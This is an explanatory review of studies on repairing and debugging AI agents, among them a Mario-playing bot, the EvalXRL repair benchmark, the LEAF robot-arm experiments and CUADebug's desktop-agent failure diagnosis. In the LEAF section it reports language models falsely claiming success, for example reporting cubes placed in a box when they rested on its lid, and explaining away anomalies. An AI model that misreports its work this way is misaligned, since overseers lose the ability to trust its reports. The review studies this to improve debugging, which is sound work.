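Repairing an agent takes more than predicting its behaviour. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) asked 13 non-experts in reinforcement learning to repair a bot that played a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* Participants could pause the game and ask why the bot had chosen an action, or why it hadn't chosen another.

A program answered by filling in a sentence template with information from the bot's own decision model. Each answer gave the features of the scene that seemed to matter, the risk of the action and the bot's current goal. The program found the goal by simulating the next two seconds and identifying the largest source of reward. These explanations were closer to self-reports than the coffee study's images were, although the wording came from the template.

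The user could then edit the explanation, for example by changing the action from running right to jumping right and the goal from making progress to killing an enemy. The program retrained the bot for similar situations, usually within 30 seconds.

One of three faults made Mario run into enemies when there were coins above him. The bot's explanation was that running right was certainly safe. This was false in the game but apparently true in the bot's model of the game, where Arzate Cruz and Igarashi believe the fault lay. An explanation can thus help an engineer by accurately stating the agent's mistake.

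Twelve of the 13 participants repaired the bot well enough for it to finish the level, and repairing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. However, every participant had the explanations and used the same sentences as controls to make the repairs. Someone who ignored the explanations and just chose a better action and goal from the menus might have done as well. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also trained eight new bots with adjusted rewards, which took three to seven hours per bot, and none overcame all three faults. This comparison shows that quick, local repairs are valuable, but it doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

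EvalXRL, the benchmark that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, includes the missing comparison. A language model that writes code tries to repair a deliberately broken agent, once with an explanation tool and once without. In both cases it can read the source code, run experiments and retrain the agent. If $P$ is the agent's performance, the repair score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{healthy}} - P_{\text{broken}}},$$

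with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1.

Suppose the broken agent earns 2 points and a healthy one earns 10. With the explanation, the coding model raises the broken agent to 8 points, for a score of $(8-2)/(10-2) = 0.75$. Without it, the coding model raises the agent to 6 points, for a score of $(6-2)/(10-2) = 0.5$. The explanation's lift is the difference, 0.25. The plan is to repeat every combination of fault and explanation method at least six times, because training and debugging vary from run to run.

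In a further condition, the coding model receives a plain description of the fault. If its repair is still inadequate, the difficulty is in making the fix rather than finding the cause.

Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. They expect this when a method confidently reports a symptom that is real but didn't cause the failure. One of their planned test environments is a grid with small treasures worth 1 point and large ones worth 10. In one fault, the agent multiplies the value of a reward by 0.3 for every step it must wait, instead of 0.99. If a large treasure is four steps further away than a small one, its relative value to the agent is

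$$10 \times 0.3^4 \approx 0.08,$$

so the agent goes for the small treasure. With the correct factor of 0.99, the large one would be worth about 9.6.

The statement "I am going to the small treasure" would be true. But a coding model might infer from it that the reward for large treasures is too low, and raise it. The model would have to raise the reward from 10 to more than 123 to change this choice, and the agent would still undervalue everything else that takes time to reach. Two other planned faults, a reward set too low for large treasures and a badly designed penalty for each step, also make the agent stay near small treasures. The statement is consistent with all three faults, so it does not identify which one to repair.

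The limits on the score could hide such harm. If a misleading explanation left the agent earning 1 point instead of 2, the formula would give $-0.125$, but the reported score would be 0, the same as for no improvement. Rachum and colleagues therefore also plan to report the score without limits and to test their prediction with that version.

The paper presented a design with no results and left the first trial to a follow-up paper. Any gains may be modest. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mills and colleagues in which no explanation method helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than it could with no explanation.

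The benchmark does not require the coding model to name the cause, so a lucky fix scores as well as one based on a correct diagnosis. Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about a dozen people with software experience to see whether they agree with the model's judgements.

### Agents that diagnose their own failures

An agent that writes about its failures can also try to use its own diagnosis. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models controlling a simulated robot arm. Each of the 40 tasks contains a hidden obstacle that makes the obvious approach fail. In one, the robot must put blue cubes in a box, but the box has a nearly invisible lid and the cubes end up on top of it.

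For eight tasks involving hidden shapes or physical properties, the researchers collected each model's failed first attempts. They then gave fresh copies of the model the record of the failure, different amounts of added information, and one chance to retry. They ran every retry twice.

| Information about the failure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
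| Also the measured error | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a tested way to fix it | 83% | 86% | 58% |

The stronger models could usually make the repair once they were told the cause. Sonnet 5.5 improved too, but it still failed in about 40% of retries because it also had trouble handling objects. The benchmark's designers had planted the cause and supplied it to the models, so the result shows how much a correct diagnosis helps but not how often an agent can produce one.

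A detailed fix didn't always help more than knowing the cause. Opus 5.5 did worse with the fix by three runs and Sonnet 5.5 by one, though differences this small may be due to chance. In the logs, both models followed the prescribed movements mechanically when something shifted.

The models' diagnoses were often wrong. When the GPT and Opus models missed the cause, they blamed an imprecise movement in 51% of attempts and changed details such as speed or force. In another 33%, they treated the anomaly as a normal part of the scene. In the lid task, Opus 5.5's gripper stopped about two centimetres too high. The model concluded that the cube had reached the bottom of the box, released it, and later reported that the cubes were in place. Four models made a total of 36 attempts at this task, and none removed the lid.

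An engineer who read Opus's account would find the vital clue, the unexpected stop, next to a false explanation of it. In the lid task and another with a similarly subtle obstacle, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5 had noticed something odd and explained it away in 69% of the cases where they wrongly claimed success. The observations in an agent's self-report may be more useful for diagnosis than its conclusions.

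Another LEAF experiment comes close to measuring what an agent's narration adds. Each task comes in three versions. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 up to two more attempts at each of 57 versions it had failed the first time, and varied what it could see of its earlier attempts.

| Record of earlier attempts | Versions solved on a retry |
|---|---|
| Everything, including reasoning, commands and notes | 36 of 57 |
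| Camera images, the robot's status replies and the outcome | 29 of 57 |
| Camera images and the outcome | 22 of 57 |
| Nothing | 14 of 57 |

The model solved seven more versions with the full record than with one that left out its reasoning, commands and notes. Xie and colleagues do not list this difference as statistically significant. It also can't be credited to the reasoning alone, because a list of commands would be useful without any explanation. The reader was the same model that had failed, rather than an engineer looking for the fault.

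Changing how an agent records its failures may help. Xie and colleagues instructed the model to investigate surprises with a small test movement, write down only facts after a failure, and change at least one important choice on the next attempt. With GPT-6.1-Sol, success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, and false claims of completion fell from 22% to 14%. The instructions also included rechecking every completed step, so the factual notes may account for only part of the gain.

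*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's diagnosis of its own failure with diagnoses from other sources. The agents operated a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. A wrong click at step 8 might not cause a visible failure until step 40, so people traced each of 204 failed runs back to the first step that introduced the decisive mistake. Two annotators chose exactly the same step in 85.8% of cases before discussing their answers.

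The researchers also built an automatic debugger that can inspect any step of a run, including the agent's action, its written reasoning, and the screen before and after. The debugger then submits its guess at the step where the failure began, along with the type of error, the evidence and a correction. On 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a debugger using Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same step as the annotators 29.2% of the time, compared with 20.8% when the same model read the whole run in one pass.

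The researchers then restarted Claude from just before the mistake and gave it different kinds of guidance.

| Guidance for the new attempt | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| History of the run only | 20 of 144 (13.9%) |
| The agent's own diagnosis | 22 of 144 (15.3%) |
| The debugger's diagnosis | 41 of 144 (28.5%) |
| The debugger's diagnosis, with lessons from earlier failures | 43 of 144 (29.9%) |
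| A person's diagnosis | 46 of 144 (31.9%) |

The agent recovered only two more runs with its own diagnosis than with the history alone, and about twice as many runs with the debugger's diagnosis. However, the prompts differed in format as well as in who made the diagnosis. The debugger without lessons from earlier failures also restarted the agent from the step the debugger had identified, while the other conditions used the one the annotators had identified, so Zhang and colleagues describe this as a comparison of whole packages.

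In a more controlled test, every condition continued from the point where the original run had ended. The agent's own diagnosis again added little, raising recovery from 12.5% to 13.9%. Recovery was 21.5% with the debugger alone, 25.7% with the debugger and lessons from earlier failures, and 29.2% with a person's diagnosis.

In the first test, the debugger's guidance worked almost as well as a person's, even though it matched the annotators on both the step and the exact type of error in only 19.4% of runs. Its corrections may have helped even when its account of the cause was incomplete or wrong, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

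The debugger always had the failed agent's written reasoning as well as the screenshots and actions. The reasoning could show that the agent meant to click one button but clicked another. It could also mislead the debugger if the agent had misread the screen and described it confidently. Zhang and colleagues did not run the debugger without the reasoning, so their results don't show whether it helped.

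### The comparison still missing

None of these studies compared how engineers debug the same faults in the same agent with and without the agent's own narration. The Thought Cloning debugging episode also lacked this comparison.

To make the comparison fair, the experimenter should hide the narration from one group of engineers rather than switch it off in the agent. Many agents use their own text as input, so switching it off may change their behaviour, and the two groups would then be debugging different agents. Both groups should have the usual video, code and logs. A third group could read fluent narration from an unrelated run. If this group did as well as the group with the real narration, the benefit would probably come from having some idea to start with rather than from what the agent had reported.

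A study's result could depend on which faults it includes. If the key-fetching robot misreads "key" as "ball", it will probably say it is going to the ball, which would lead an engineer straight to the fault. If it has learned to follow yellow mats, it will still say it is going to the key. Narration would look very helpful in a study that used only the first kind of fault, and harmful in one that used only the second. Studies of coding agents should include some faults that can be detected only from an action the final report omits.

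The experimenter should ask engineers to name the cause of the fault, say how confident they are and attempt a repair. These three results should be scored separately because, as in the yellow mat case, narration might make engineers more confident in a wrong answer.

Researchers could run a first version of this experiment with a language model acting as the engineer. They could add the agent's narration to EvalXRL as another explanation method, and have the CUADebug debugger diagnose the 204 annotated failures again with the agent's reasoning removed. They would still need to repeat the experiment with human engineers, who may not benefit from the same explanations as a language model.
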